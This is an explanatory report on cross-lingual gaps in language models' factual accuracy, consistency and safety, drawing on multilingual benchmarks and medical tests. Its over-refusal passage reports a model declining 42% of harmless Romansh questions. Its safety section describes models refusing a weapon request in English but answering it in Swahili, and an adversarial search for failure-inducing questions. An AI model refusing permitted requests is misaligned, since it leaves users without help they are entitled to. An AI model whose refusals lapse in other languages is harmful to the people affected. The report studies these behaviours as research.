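# How Language Model Accuracy, Consistency and Safety Vary Across Languages

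## What is meant by a gap between languages?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Companies offer the same model to people who write in a hundred or more languages, but it does not serve them all equally well. It may answer a factual question correctly in English but not in Yoruba, or refuse a dangerous request in one language and fulfil it in another. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "language gap" and places it between a few globally dominant languages and the many others. Efforts to make models safe have also focused mainly on English. A person who relies on a model in Yoruba or Bulgarian therefore needs to know how much of the evidence from English applies to their language.

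### Accuracy, consistency and safety

Suppose someone asks a model in English for the official language of Suriname, and it correctly answers Dutch, but when the same person asks in Swahili, it answers Portuguese. Tests of factual knowledge contain many items of this kind. Two thirds of the 1,500 claims in *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) concern official languages, shared borders or twin cities.

The Swahili answer is wrong, which lowers the model's accuracy in Swahili. The accuracy gap is the difference between a model's accuracy on a test in English, or another reference language, and its accuracy on the same questions in a given language. The two answers also contradict each other, which lowers the model's cross-lingual consistency. This is how often a model gives the same answer to the same question in different languages, whether or not the answer is right.

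If the model had answered Portuguese both times, it would have been consistent but wrong. To avoid rewarding such shared errors, *Fair Fact-Checking* takes only the claims that a model judges correctly in English and reports the fraction that it also judges correctly in the other language, or 1 − P(other language wrong | English right). A model that judges 80 claims correctly in English, and 60 of those 80 correctly in Swahili, scores 75%.

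A model can also be inconsistent across languages without an accuracy gap. If it answers 70 of 100 questions correctly in English and 70 in Swahili, its accuracy is the same in both, but it may get different questions right in each. As many as 60 of the 100 could be answered correctly in only one of the two languages. Some questions have no correct answer, so the answers can be checked for consistency but not for accuracy. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put identical questions about Swiss popular votes to eight models in German, French, Italian and Romansh, a small language of eastern Switzerland. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes, and a model from the French company Mistral did so on 50.0%.

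The reverse case, an accuracy gap without a contradiction, arises in fewer situations. It occurs when the model correctly answers "Dutch" in English but says in Swahili that it does not know. If a model always gives an answer and each question has only one right answer, an accuracy gap means that some answers must differ between the languages. For example, if the model is asked the same 100 questions in two languages and gets 80 right in one and 60 in the other, at least 20 of its answers differ.

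One pair of answers proves little, because models usually generate words with some randomness and can answer the same question differently even in one language. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) therefore sampled ten answers to each question at each of two randomness settings, with varied wording, and compared how often each answer came up in each language. It tested four models, all from 2025, and their answers still varied systematically between languages. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), which used the same trivia questions in six languages, found that larger models were more accurate overall, but several with more than 20 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) still did noticeably better in some languages than in others.

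Safety concerns what a model does with a harmful request. The model in the example might answer the Suriname question correctly in both languages, but refuse to explain how to make a weapon in English and explain it in Swahili. It would then have a gap in safety but not in accuracy. It could also answer factual questions poorly in Swahili while refusing harmful requests in both languages. Peppin and colleagues reproduce a 2024 result in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, gave both harmful and irrelevant replies more often in lower-resource languages than in higher-resource ones. Irrelevant replies suggest weak command of the language, and a model may look safe only because it misread a dangerous request.

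Refusal rates for harmless requests also differ between languages. The Mistral model in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* refused 42% of the Romansh questions about votes, an example of over-refusal (declining a harmless request). Of the roughly 28 Romansh answers it did give, 82% were "yes", compared with 17% in German. Counting refusals as "no" would lower the Romansh figure to about 48%, so much of the apparent inconsistency depends on how researchers treat refusals.

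### How one model comes to handle many languages

Before a model processes text, a separate component called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, each a word or part of one. The tokenizer uses a fixed list of pieces, which developers usually compile from frequent strings in a large sample of text. A common English word is often a single token, but a word in a language that barely appeared in the sample may break into many. Peppin and colleagues show, with data from 2023, that ChatGPT needed far more tokens for the same content in many non-Latin scripts, which makes each request slower and more expensive.

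The model turns each token into a list of numbers, passes these lists through many layers of calculation and predicts the next token. Training adjusts the numbers used in those calculations, called weights, to improve the model's predictions across a very large collection of text in different languages. The model learns Swahili from this text, without a built-in dictionary or grammar. Because it uses the same weights for every language, what it learns from English text can sometimes help it in Swahili, an effect known as cross-lingual transfer.

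The mixture of languages in training data is partly accidental. Web collections that supposedly hold one language usually contain others, so most models are trained on many languages that their developers never set out to support. So a developer's list of supported languages is a poor guide. Peppin and colleagues note that Mistral claimed support for only a handful of languages, while many people used its models in others.

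Post-training follows this first pass and trains the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, largely using example requests and responses. According to Peppin and colleagues, the datasets for instruction training were almost entirely in English. Their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and developers do not consistently disclose language coverage, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much this has changed for the newest models. A model may therefore have been trained on a fair amount of text in a language but on few examples of good answers or refusals in it.

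Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its trained weights, without search or supplied documents. A model can state a fact in response to one wording and miss it in response to another, because the weights do not store facts as entries that a program could look up. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) describes the multilingual version of this problem, in which models acquire a great deal of knowledge from mostly English text but often fail to express it reliably in other languages.

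An internal representation is the pattern of numbers that stands for a word, entity or idea inside a model while it computes an answer. If the English and Swahili words for "language" produce similar patterns, later layers can process them in the same way, and a fact learned in English becomes easier to use in Swahili. Languages share representations to varying degrees, and Peppin and colleagues describe the "concept space" of current models as oriented more towards English than towards other languages.

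A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. It may be in a different language from the question. For example, a model may receive a question in Swahili, reason in English and reply in Swahili. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) presented a test of language proficiency in 30 languages in *M-GATE*. They found that turning on reasoning reliably improved translation, but helped less with detecting grammatical errors and made some models worse at that task.

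### How much text each language has

The best public indication of how much text is available in a language comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies a large sample of the web about once a month and releases the copies for free. A typical release holds more than two billion pages. Software called CLD2 labels each page with its main language, and Common Crawl publishes each language's share of the pages. Burkert and colleagues reprint the shares from the March 2026 release (CC-MAIN-2026-12) next to estimates of the number of speakers, including second-language speakers.

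| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | more than 1,500 | 41.06 |
| German | 135 | 5.98 |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65 |
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010 |
| Assamese | 23.6 | 0.004 |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003 |

In a release of two billion pages, Kinyarwanda's 0.003% share is about 60,000 pages, compared with more than 800 million in English. In tests by Burkert and colleagues, translation quality had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's share, so each tenfold increase in share went with a roughly similar gain in quality.

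The figures are estimates. CLD2 probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Assamese. According to Vaughan, an engineer at the Common Crawl Foundation, it recognises 160 of the more than 7,000 languages that people speak. The share of English also depends on the unit counted. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) reports that in July 2026 English accounted for 40.6% of the pages in Common Crawl and 49.6% of the websites in a survey by the firm W3Techs. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026) likewise reports that English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses. None of these figures measures tokens, and pages vary widely in length.

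Web shares also don't show the training mix of any particular model. Common Crawl cites a finding that at least 64% of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 were trained on filtered versions of its data, and filtering can change each language's share. Developers also add books, code and other material, and they decide how often each part appears in training. The resulting mix can differ greatly from the web. For example, *AfriqueLLM* (2026), which continues the training of existing models on African languages, capped English at about one billion tokens and repeated its 258 million tokens of Yoruba to reach about the same number. This gave English and Yoruba nearly equal weight in this stage, although the models had already gone through their original training.

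Such rebalancing makes more use of the available text but does not add to it. FineWeb2, a public training corpus drawn from the web, holds more than four billion documents in languages other than English. According to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), 13.3% of them are in Russian, 7% are in French, and less than 0.5% are in African languages combined.

### Low-resource languages

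A low-resource language is a language with little digital text for training and testing models, however many people speak it. Tagalog has more than 200 times as many speakers as Icelandic but about a quarter as many pages in the March 2026 release. Burkert and colleagues attribute this to the dominance of English on the Philippine web. Among African languages, *AfrIFact* (2026) gives Yoruba 46 million speakers and Shona 11 million, but MADLAD, a web corpus covering more than 400 languages, contains slightly less text in Yoruba (239 megabytes) than in Shona (266 megabytes).

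Swahili has between 71 and 106 million speakers and 2,400 megabytes in the same corpus, ten times as much as Yoruba. That is more than most African languages have, but Stanford HAI's *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025) still gives Swahili as an example of a low-resource language. Welsh has fewer than a million speakers, but its Wikipedia edition ranks 44th by number of articles, ahead of the Swahili edition, which ranks 71st with about 127,000 articles in September 2026.

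Article counts can also be misleading. The 17th-largest Wikipedia, with 1.27 million articles, is in Waray, a language of about 3.6 million people in the Philippines. Automated programs wrote most of it, and it has only about 80 active users. Such text adds volume but gives a model little evidence of how people write. This is one reason Stanford HAI's account of low-resource languages includes poor and unrepresentative data as well as scarce data.

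Researchers distinguish high-resource from low-resource languages in different ways. *In Data or Invisible* (2026) reports that most of the studies it reviewed use only these two categories, and some assign languages to them using descriptions that are hard to measure, such as "less studied". It found only one scheme based on counts, which compares the number of annotated text collections in a language (the labelled examples developers need for training on specific tasks and for testing) with the number of its Wikipedia articles. These two quantities can diverge. Persian accounts for 0.70% of pages in the July 2026 release, slightly more than Arabic, but *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* argues that it lacks annotated data far more than raw text.

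Developers' investment choices matter too. Burkert and colleagues place Korean and Arabic in their top tier of languages because every major laboratory gives them dedicated post-training and evaluation, although both have a smaller share of the web than Czech or Indonesian. They also place Icelandic a tier above Tagalog, although Tagalog has far more speakers.

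## How is a gap between languages measured, and what can distort the number?

To compare a model's accuracy in two languages, researchers need questions that are equally hard in both. They usually translate an English test to create a parallel benchmark, which has the same questions in every language and lets them compare scores question by question. Any difference in score is meant to reflect only the language, but it can also come from the translation, the subject of the questions, the grading or luck.

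### Global-MMLU, a translated exam

Many parallel benchmarks derive from MMLU, a set of about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice exam questions in English, covering 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) extended it to 41 more languages in *Global MMLU*. They first translated every question with Google Translate. They chose it over a language model partly because models tend to favour text they generated, which could give the translating model an advantage on the test. People then edited or replaced some of the translations.

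| Languages | Source of the translations |
|---|---|
| Arabic, French, Hindi, Spanish | Google Translate; paid professionals edited an average of 789 questions per language |
| Bengali, Chinese, German, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Swahili, Yoruba | Professional translations that OpenAI had already released |
| Amharic, Czech, Malay, Persian, Romanian, Russian, Sinhala, Telugu, Turkish, Ukrainian, Vietnamese | Google Translate; volunteers edited an average of 362 questions per language |
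| The other 16, including Dutch, Hausa, Igbo and Somali | Google Translate only |

Translation quality can therefore vary widely within one benchmark. In the volunteer-edited languages, volunteers changed fewer than 3% of the questions on average, so a score in Amharic or Sinhala is based almost entirely on Google's unedited translations.

Singh and colleagues measured how much of MMLU depends on local knowledge by having 200 professional and volunteer annotators read 2,850 of its questions in English, 50 from each subject. At least three annotators judged whether each question required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. A question counted as culturally sensitive if at least half of them agreed on one of these three labels, and otherwise as culturally neutral. This gave 792 sensitive questions (28%) and 2,058 neutral ones, and the translated versions carry the same labels.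 Of the questions with a culture label, 86.5% concerned Western culture, and nearly three quarters of those required knowledge of the United States.

Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models in each language on the whole sample and on each of its two parts. Compared with the whole-sample ranking, an average of 3.4 models changed rank on the neutral questions, by a total of 3.7 places. On the sensitive questions, an average of 5.7 models changed rank, by a total of 7.3 places. Most moves were small. No model moved more than three places in any of the 16 languages shown in the conference version of *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2025). Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, dropped three places on the sensitive questions in five of those languages.

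The contrast between 3.7 and 7.3 places probably overstates the effect of culture. The neutral questions make up 72% of the whole sample, so the ranking on them was bound to resemble the overall ranking. Science and mathematics account for 45% of the neutral questions but only 3% of the sensitive ones, 56% of which are in the humanities. A model that is strong in science can therefore rank lower on the sensitive questions for reasons unrelated to culture. On average, models scored higher on the sensitive questions, which Singh and colleagues attribute to this mix of subjects. On a smaller version, with 200 sensitive and 200 neutral questions per language, all translated or checked by people, models scored higher on the neutral questions.

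### Exams from local sources

Singh and colleagues labelled MMLU's American questions but did not add questions about other places. Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) instead started from exams that people in a country already take. For *INCLUDE*, they collected 197,243 multiple-choice questions from 1,926 exams in 44 languages, ranging from school tests to medical licensing and driving tests. Native speakers checked about 60% of the questions against the original documents, and the rest came from existing benchmarks. To save effort, the team assigned regional labels to whole exams instead of single questions, so a question about general economic theory in a business exam carries the same label as one about local business practice. Comparisons between regional and universal knowledge are therefore approximate.

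*MILU* (Verma, Khan and colleagues, 2024) collects 79,617 questions in ten Indian languages and English from national and state exams. To show how its content differs from MMLU's, the paper pairs an MMLU question about a guitar string with a MILU question about a sitar, and a question about the US Supreme Court with one about a decision by the government of Maharashtra.

Some of MILU's questions are machine-translated rather than taken from local exams. Where a subject had fewer than 100 questions in a language, Verma and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to translate questions from the English set. Translated questions make up a quarter of the benchmark, but the share varies widely by language. GPT-4o translated 115 of the 14,837 Hindi questions and 3,411 of the 4,099 Punjabi ones. It also had the highest average score of the models tested, 74.7%, and may have benefited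 from being tested on its own translations.

Local exams are better evidence of how useful a model is in a particular place, but they do not isolate the effect of language. GPT-4o scored 81.8% on MILU's English questions and 70.1% on those in Odia, an eastern Indian language. The two sets contain different questions, so some of the 11.7-point difference may come from harder exams. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) raises the same objection to INCLUDE, where a German score may come from driving-test questions and a French score from other topics. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) addresses this by pairing each local question in its 91 languages with an English translation.

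### Translation errors and American questions

A translation error can make a question harder in one language only, and the lower score then looks like a weakness of the model. Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues (2025) measured this in *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Translation for Expanding Multilingual Benchmarks* by testing models on both human and machine translations of the same questions. One task was to choose the more likely ending of a short story. With human translations, Aya-101, a model trained on 101 languages, answered 94% correctly in both Spanish and Burmese. With machine translations, it still scored 94% in Spanish but only 86% in Burmese. Testing with machine translations alone would therefore have shown an eight-point gap between the two languages that doesn't appear with human translations.

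Differences of this size were not typical. Rajaee and colleagues found that scores on human and machine translations differed by about 2.6 points on average across all tasks and models, and models sometimes scored higher on the machine version. The languages also stayed in broadly the same order. Machine translation is therefore good enough to rank languages roughly, but not to show that a model is a few points worse in a particular one.

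A well-translated question can still depend on American knowledge. *LAG-MMLU* (Etori, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents 500 MMLU questions in Latvian and in Giriama, a language of coastal Kenya. One question asks what type of ocean Columbus sailed in 1492, according to the children's rhyme. The machine translation put the Latvian answers in the wrong grammatical case, and a native speaker corrected them. But the right answer, "blue", comes from the English line "Columbus sailed the ocean blue", which few Latvian or Giriama speakers are likely to know. Another question asks which policy "the Fed" might adopt in a recession, without explaining that this is the US central bank.

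A model that answers these questions correctly in Latvian has transferred American knowledge into Latvian, but this is weak evidence that it can answer questions about Latvian law or customs. Conversely, if a question relies on a rhyme or pun that disappears in translation, a model may get it wrong in Latvian even though its Latvian is good.

### Relative scores, errors and lucky guesses

Developers often report a relative score, which is a model's accuracy in a language as a percentage of its accuracy in English. This makes models of different ability easier to compare, but it can make a gap look smaller than it feels to a user.

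A relative score can make a large difference in error rates look small. If a model has an accuracy of 94% in English and a relative score of 96.3% in another language, its accuracy in that language is 0.94 × 0.963, or about 90.5%. The model makes about 9.5 errors per hundred questions in that language, compared with 6 in English, so a user of that language gets a wrong answer about 58% more often.

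Multiple-choice tests also hide part of the gap, because a model that does not know an answer can still guess it. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and picks at random among four options on the rest. It will guess a quarter of the rest correctly, so its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. Solving for *k* gives the correction for guessing:

*k* = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

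In the assumed example, the correction lowers the English score from 94% to 92% and the other score from 90.5% to about 87.4%. The relative score falls from 96.3% to about 95%. The ratio between the error rates does not change, because the correction increases both by the same factor.

The correction is small for a strong model but can change the conclusion for a weak one. On MILU, Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, scored 34.4% in English and 25.4% in Bengali, a relative score of 74%. After the correction, the scores are about 12.5% and 0.5%, and the relative score is about 4%. Without the correction, the model would appear to keep most of its ability in Bengali, when it was almost entirely guessing. The formula is still an approximation, since models may rule out some options or prefer certain positions in the list.

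### Weak judges and round-trip translation

A program can grade multiple-choice answers by comparing letters, but grading written answers requires reading them. Researchers often give this task to another language model, called a model judge. If the judge is weaker in the tested language, it may reject correct answers, which widens the measured gap, or overlook mistakes, which narrows it.

Rajaee and colleagues used Google's Gemma 3 27B as a judge to look for errors in their machine-translated questions. They expected serious errors to be more common in the questions that Aya-101 answered correctly in the human translation but wrongly in the machine translation. In most languages the judge did find slightly more, but in Basque it found an average of 2.17 serious errors per question in this group and 2.19 across all questions. Either translation errors did not cause the wrong answers in Basque,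 or the judge could not identify the ones that did. When they removed the questions with more than two serious errors, the difference between human and machine translation shrank in about a third of the comparisons, grew in a few and stayed the same in the rest.

Skorobogat and colleagues propose a test in which the judge reads only English. The model translates an English text through four other languages in turn, then back into English, and the judge, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, compares the result with the original. It deducts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, such as a complete loss of meaning. A text passes if it scores at least 80, so one critical error fails it. The test uses 200 texts and eight sequences of languages. The table shows the percentage of texts that passed for five of the 22 models and settings tested.

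| Model | High-resource sequences | Medium-resource sequences | Low-resource sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 97.0 | 94.7 | 59.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B (Instruct) | 89.0 | 81.3 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (Thinking) | 89.5 | 82.0 | 28.0 |
| GLM-5 (Thinking) | 89.8 | 80.0 | 18.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 81.3 | 57.7 | 1.0 |

These pass rates are for whole sequences, not single languages. One of the two low-resource sequences runs through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani, and a serious error in Quechua spoils every later translation. If each of the five translations a text goes through had an independent 90% chance of success, 59% of texts would pass, about the same as Gemini-3-Flash's result. That result is also an average of 78.5% for the African sequence and 40.0% for the South American one.

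Skorobogat and colleagues support the method with a correlation of 0.94 between its scores and users' ratings of models on the website LMArena. That comparison included only six model versions and seven well-resourced languages, among them Chinese, French and German, so it is little evidence that scores for low-resource languages match what users experience. The method can also miss clumsy or overly formal text in Swahili, for example, because the text can become normal English when translated back. However, a separate test with idioms and ambiguous sentences ranked the models in much the same order.

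Still, the test measures something that exam questions largely miss. Skorobogat and colleagues examined one Qwen model's mistakes on INCLUDE and found that over 96% of those in Bengali and Chinese came from missing or wrong facts, and almost none from misreading the question. A good INCLUDE score in Bengali is therefore limited evidence that a model writes Bengali well. Skorobogat and colleagues also count Global-MMLU among the tests that no longer challenge the strongest models.

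### The choice of languages and questions

An average for "low-resource languages" depends on which ones a benchmark includes. Tests need translators and reviewers, so they tend to cover the better-supported of these languages. To estimate the effect, Rajaee and colleagues machine-translated four common tests into 198 languages and ran three older model families, XLM-R, BLOOMz and Aya-101, on them. They compared the average for the languages in each original test with the average for the much larger set.

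For high-resource languages, the averages for the original selection and the wider group were usually close, but for low-resource languages the original selection mostly overstated the models' accuracy. Rajaee and colleagues put the overestimate at up to 4 points in their introduction, but their detailed results include larger ones. On a two-choice test of everyday cause and effect, BLOOMz averaged 63.0% in the original low-resource languages and 54.3% in the wider group, a difference of 8.7 points. The lower score is only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. On the story-ending task, its averages were 79.4% in the original languages and 64.5% in the wider group.

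Some of this difference may come from translation, because all of these scores used machine-translated questions and the translation system was worse in languages with less data. Aya-101 also did slightly better in the wider group on two of its three tests. A bias in the same direction is plausible for current models, but its size may differ.

The choice of questions can have an even larger effect. MBZUAI's *New method reveals major cross-lingual gaps in language models* (2025) describes a method for finding questions that expose a gap. The researchers used GPT-4o to translate questions from English datasets. A search program then made small changes meant to preserve the meaning but make the question harder in the other language. It used beam search, which keeps several promising versions at each step and builds on those. The team collected about 6,000 question pairs this way and used them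 to test ten models in 16 languages.

The models answered nearly all of the English questions correctly, but their accuracy fell by more than 50% on average in the other languages. GPT-4o's fell by 60% in Amharic, and the average drop in Chinese, a language with plenty of training data, was nearly 60%. The researchers selected the questions for causing failures, so these figures do not mean that the models fail half of all questions outside English. They do show that such failures exist, and finding them cost only about five US cents per question on average. The cost was considerably higher in French, German and Spanish, which suggests that the failures are rarer in those languages.

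### Testing one's own language

Because published scores depend on so many choices, a bilingual person may learn more from a small test of their own. Suppose a Latvian speaker chooses 200 questions with clear answers in the subject they care about, including some from Latvian sources. They check that each question means the same in Latvian and English, ask the two versions in separate conversations with the same settings, and grade the answers themselves. The results might look like this:

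| | Right in Latvian | Wrong in Latvian |
|---|---|---|
| Right in English | 136 | 24 |
| Wrong in English | 8 | 32 |

The model answered 160 questions correctly in English (80%) and 144 in Latvian (72%), so the gap is 8 points. To see whether this could be luck, the tester can ignore the 168 questions that had the same result in both languages, because they favour neither. That leaves 32 questions. If the model were equally good in both languages, each of these would be as likely to favour Latvian as English, and the expected split would be 16 to 16. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

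(24 − 8)² / (24 + 8) = 256 / 32 = 8

A value of 8 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005. If there were no real difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 200 such tests. An exact calculation, which is better for small numbers, gives a p-value of 0.007.

Pairing matters because some questions are harder than others. If the tester had asked 200 questions in English and a different 200 in Latvian, one set might have been harder by chance. The same scores of 80% and 72% would then give a p-value of about 0.06, which is much weaker evidence. Using the same questions removes this source of error. It also makes the uncertainty of the gap easier to state. In the paired test, the 95% range is roughly 3 to 13 points.

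The paired test requires more than the two accuracy scores. An 8-point gap could also arise from 54 questions that were right only in English and 38 that were right only in Latvian. The statistic would be 16² / 92, or about 2.8, with a p-value of about 0.1. Many published comparisons give only a score and a margin of error for each language, so readers cannot do this calculation.

The test also cannot separate the effect of language from random variation in a model's answers. Running the English questions twice shows how many results change when the language stays the same. If about 30 questions change between the two English runs, most of the 32 differences in the table may be random, although random changes alone are unlikely to split three to one in favour of English.

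## How much factual accuracy is lost outside English today?

On translated exam questions, the strongest models of late 2026 are almost as accurate in Yoruba as in English. Smaller models lose more accuracy, as did larger models a year earlier. Exam scores are a poor guide to accuracy in some other uses. On medical questions, many models lose far more accuracy in Zulu than in Thai, and chatbots that search the web make about twice as many mistakes about the news in Hindi as in French or Turkish.

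### Translated exam questions

Anthropic tests its Claude models on Global-MMLU and publishes their relative scores in 14 languages. The table shows the scores for six of these languages, from Anthropic's *Multilingual support* as of 23 November 2026, with the lightest model on the left and the strongest on the right.

| Language | Haiku 5.5 (%) | Sonnet 5.5 (%) | Opus 5.5 (%) | Fable 5.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
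| Spanish | 98.1 | 99.0 | 99.3 | 99.8 |
| Chinese | 97.7 | 98.5 | 99.3 | 99.6 |
| Hindi | 96.6 | 98.5 | 99.2 | 99.4 |
| Bengali | 95.4 | 97.2 | 98.6 | 99.2 |
| Swahili | 94.0 | 96.9 | 98.3 | 99.2 |
| Yoruba | 87.0 | 93.6 | 96.3 | 98.5 |

In Spanish, each of the four models keeps at least 98% of its English accuracy. In Yoruba, Fable 5.2 loses 1.5% of its English accuracy and Haiku 5.5 loses 13%. Anthropic gives no absolute scores here, so estimating the number of extra errors requires assuming an English score for each model. If Haiku 5.5 answers 90% of the questions correctly in English, it answers 78.3% correctly in Yoruba, and its errors rise from 10 to about 22 per hundred questions. If Fable 5.2 scores 94% in English, its errors rise from 6 to about 7.4 per hundred.

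Anthropic produced these figures for its own models, under favorable conditions. Every model reasoned at its highest effort setting, which is slower and more expensive than a quick reply. Anthropic also excluded questions that went unanswered or that its safety filters blocked, up to 1.7% of the questions for any one score. These exclusions make little difference for Haiku 5.5, but they could matter for Fable 5.2 because its gap is so small. If 1.7% of its Yoruba questions and none of its English ones were excluded, counting the excluded questions as errors would lower its relative score from 98.5% to about 96.8%.

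Scores this high in Yoruba are new. The next table adds figures from the June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support* and the version online in October 2025. Both used MMLU questions that professional translators translated for OpenAI.

| Model | Test | Swahili (%) | Yoruba (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 3.5 | OpenAI's translated MMLU | 64.7 | 46.1 |
| Haiku 4.5 | OpenAI's translated MMLU | 78.3 | 52.7 |
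| Haiku 5.5 | Global-MMLU | 94.0 | 87.0 |
| Sonnet 3.5 (v2) | OpenAI's translated MMLU | 83.9 | 64.9 |
| Sonnet 3.7 | OpenAI's translated MMLU | 89.2 | 76.7 |
| Sonnet 4 | OpenAI's translated MMLU | 87.1 | 76.4 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | OpenAI's translated MMLU | 91.1 | 79.7 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Global-MMLU | 96.9 | 93.6 |
| Opus 4.1 | OpenAI's translated MMLU | 89.8 | 80.3 |
| Opus 5.5 | Global-MMLU | 98.3 | 96.3 |

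On the older test, the relative score of the Sonnet models in Yoruba rose by only three points between versions 3.7 and 4.5. Sonnet 5.5 scores another 14 points higher, and the Haiku models gained 34 points between versions 4.5 and 5.5. The change of test probably explains little of the gains in Swahili and Yoruba, because both tests use the same OpenAI translations for those languages. The excluded questions are also too few to account for such large gains. The gains probably come from better models, more reasoning before each answer, or both, but the published scores do not separate the two.

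Newer models may also have seen some of the questions during training, since MMLU and its translations have been public for years. Burkert and colleagues keep their own test questions private because later models are likely to learn test items that appear on the web. Memorized answers would narrow the gap only if they helped more in Yoruba than in English, which is possible because English scores have less room to rise.

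Correcting for lucky guesses makes the older small models look even weaker in Yoruba. If Haiku 4.5 scored 80% in English, its relative score of 52.7% would mean an accuracy of 42.2% in Yoruba. The correction would lower these scores to about 73% and 23%, making the Yoruba score less than a third of the English one.

### Medical questions in nine languages

*HealMed* (2026) compares 14 models from several developers on 1,000 medical questions in each of nine languages. Two bilingual medical experts reviewed each translation from English. In the fixed-choice part, the models chose among listed answers or decided whether one clinical statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Ten of the models also answered open-ended questions.

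*HealMed* classes English, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese and Chinese as higher-resource languages and Thai, Swahili and Zulu as lower-resource ones. Its "resource gap" is the difference between a model's average accuracy in the two groups, not the gap with English. On the fixed-choice questions, the resource gap was 1.9 to 5.5 points for the five proprietary models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

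The other nine were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and most of their gaps were much larger. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, in its reasoning mode, had the best overall accuracy of these models but a gap of 21.7 points. Three models with special medical training had gaps of 13.6 to 20.8 points. Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B had nearly the same average accuracy across the nine languages (65.3% and 65.0%), but their gaps were 9.7 and 26.8 points.

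The average for the lower-resource group also combines three languages with quite different losses. In Thai, the 14 models lost about as much accuracy as in Japanese (6.1 points) and Chinese (6.5 points). Most of the group's loss was in Swahili and Zulu.

| | English | Thai | Swahili | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss of accuracy compared with English, fixed-choice questions (points) | – | 5.9 | 15.4 | 28.9 |
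| Free answers with a score below 3 out of 5 (%) | 10.3 | 22.8 | 47.2 | 59.7 |

A model judge used expert-checked reference answers to score the free-text answers for completeness, safety and agreement with medical opinion. It found wrong or unclear medical terms in 64.2% of the Zulu answers, and 30.9% of the Zulu answers were partly or wholly in another language. A patient may be unable to use such an answer even if the medical content is right.

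These averages mostly describe the open-weight models, which made up eight of the ten in the free-answer part. The two proprietary models did no worse in the lower-resource languages. GPT-5.4 averaged 4.31 out of 5 in the higher-resource languages and 4.35 in the lower-resource ones, and Gemini 3 Flash averaged 3.93 in both. The risk of asking a medical question in Zulu therefore depends heavily on the model.

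Part of the difference between proprietary and open-weight models may be due to their age. The open-weight models with general training date from 2024 and 2025, while three of the five proprietary models date from 2026. Newer open-weight models may have smaller gaps on medical questions, but two of them, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, failed most texts in the low-resource sequences of the round-trip translation test.

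The exact size of the gap remains uncertain for the strongest models. When the experts corrected the machine translations, measured accuracy in Thai, Swahili and Zulu shifted up or down by an average of 3.8 to 5.8 points, which is as large as the proprietary models' gap between high- and low-resource languages.

### Larger models and newer releases

The difference between Haiku and Fable suggests that larger models lose less accuracy outside English. In *MuBench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that size alone does not reliably reduce this loss. They used GPT-4o to translate 12 English tests, removed questions that depended on a particular culture, and compared models in 61 languages. Most of the models were base models, which have not gone through post-training.

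The table shows results from two of the tests for four sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In the factual recall test, the model chooses from a list of options to complete a statement, such as one about where Charles II of Spain was born. WinoGrande tests common sense by having the model choose between two ways to complete a sentence.

| Model | Recall, English (%) | Recall, average (%) | WinoGrande, English (%) | WinoGrande, average (%) |
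|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.4 | 27.2 | 56.9 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.7 | 37.8 | 63.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.1 | 47.4 | 67.4 | 55.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.9 | 51.7 | 72.7 | 57.7 |

On factual recall, the gap between English and the average narrowed from 32 to 21 points as the models grew, but on WinoGrande it widened from 6 to 15 points. The smallest model scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing on WinoGrande, so its accuracy had little room to fall outside English. Larger models scored higher on WinoGrande both in English and on average, but improved more in English.

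Han and colleagues conclude that the gap starts to close only when a model approaches the highest possible English score on a test. This fits the Claude results, since the strongest models already score near the maximum on MMLU in English, which lets their scores in other languages catch up. It also means a model with almost no gap on Global-MMLU may still have one on a harder test.

How developers train a model can matter more than its size. Gemma-3-27B and Qwen2.5-72B both scored between 72% and 73% on factual recall in English. Across all languages, Gemma averaged 61.7% and Qwen 52.9%, although Qwen has more than twice as many parameters. *HealMed* found the same contrast between post-trained versions of these two models on medical questions.

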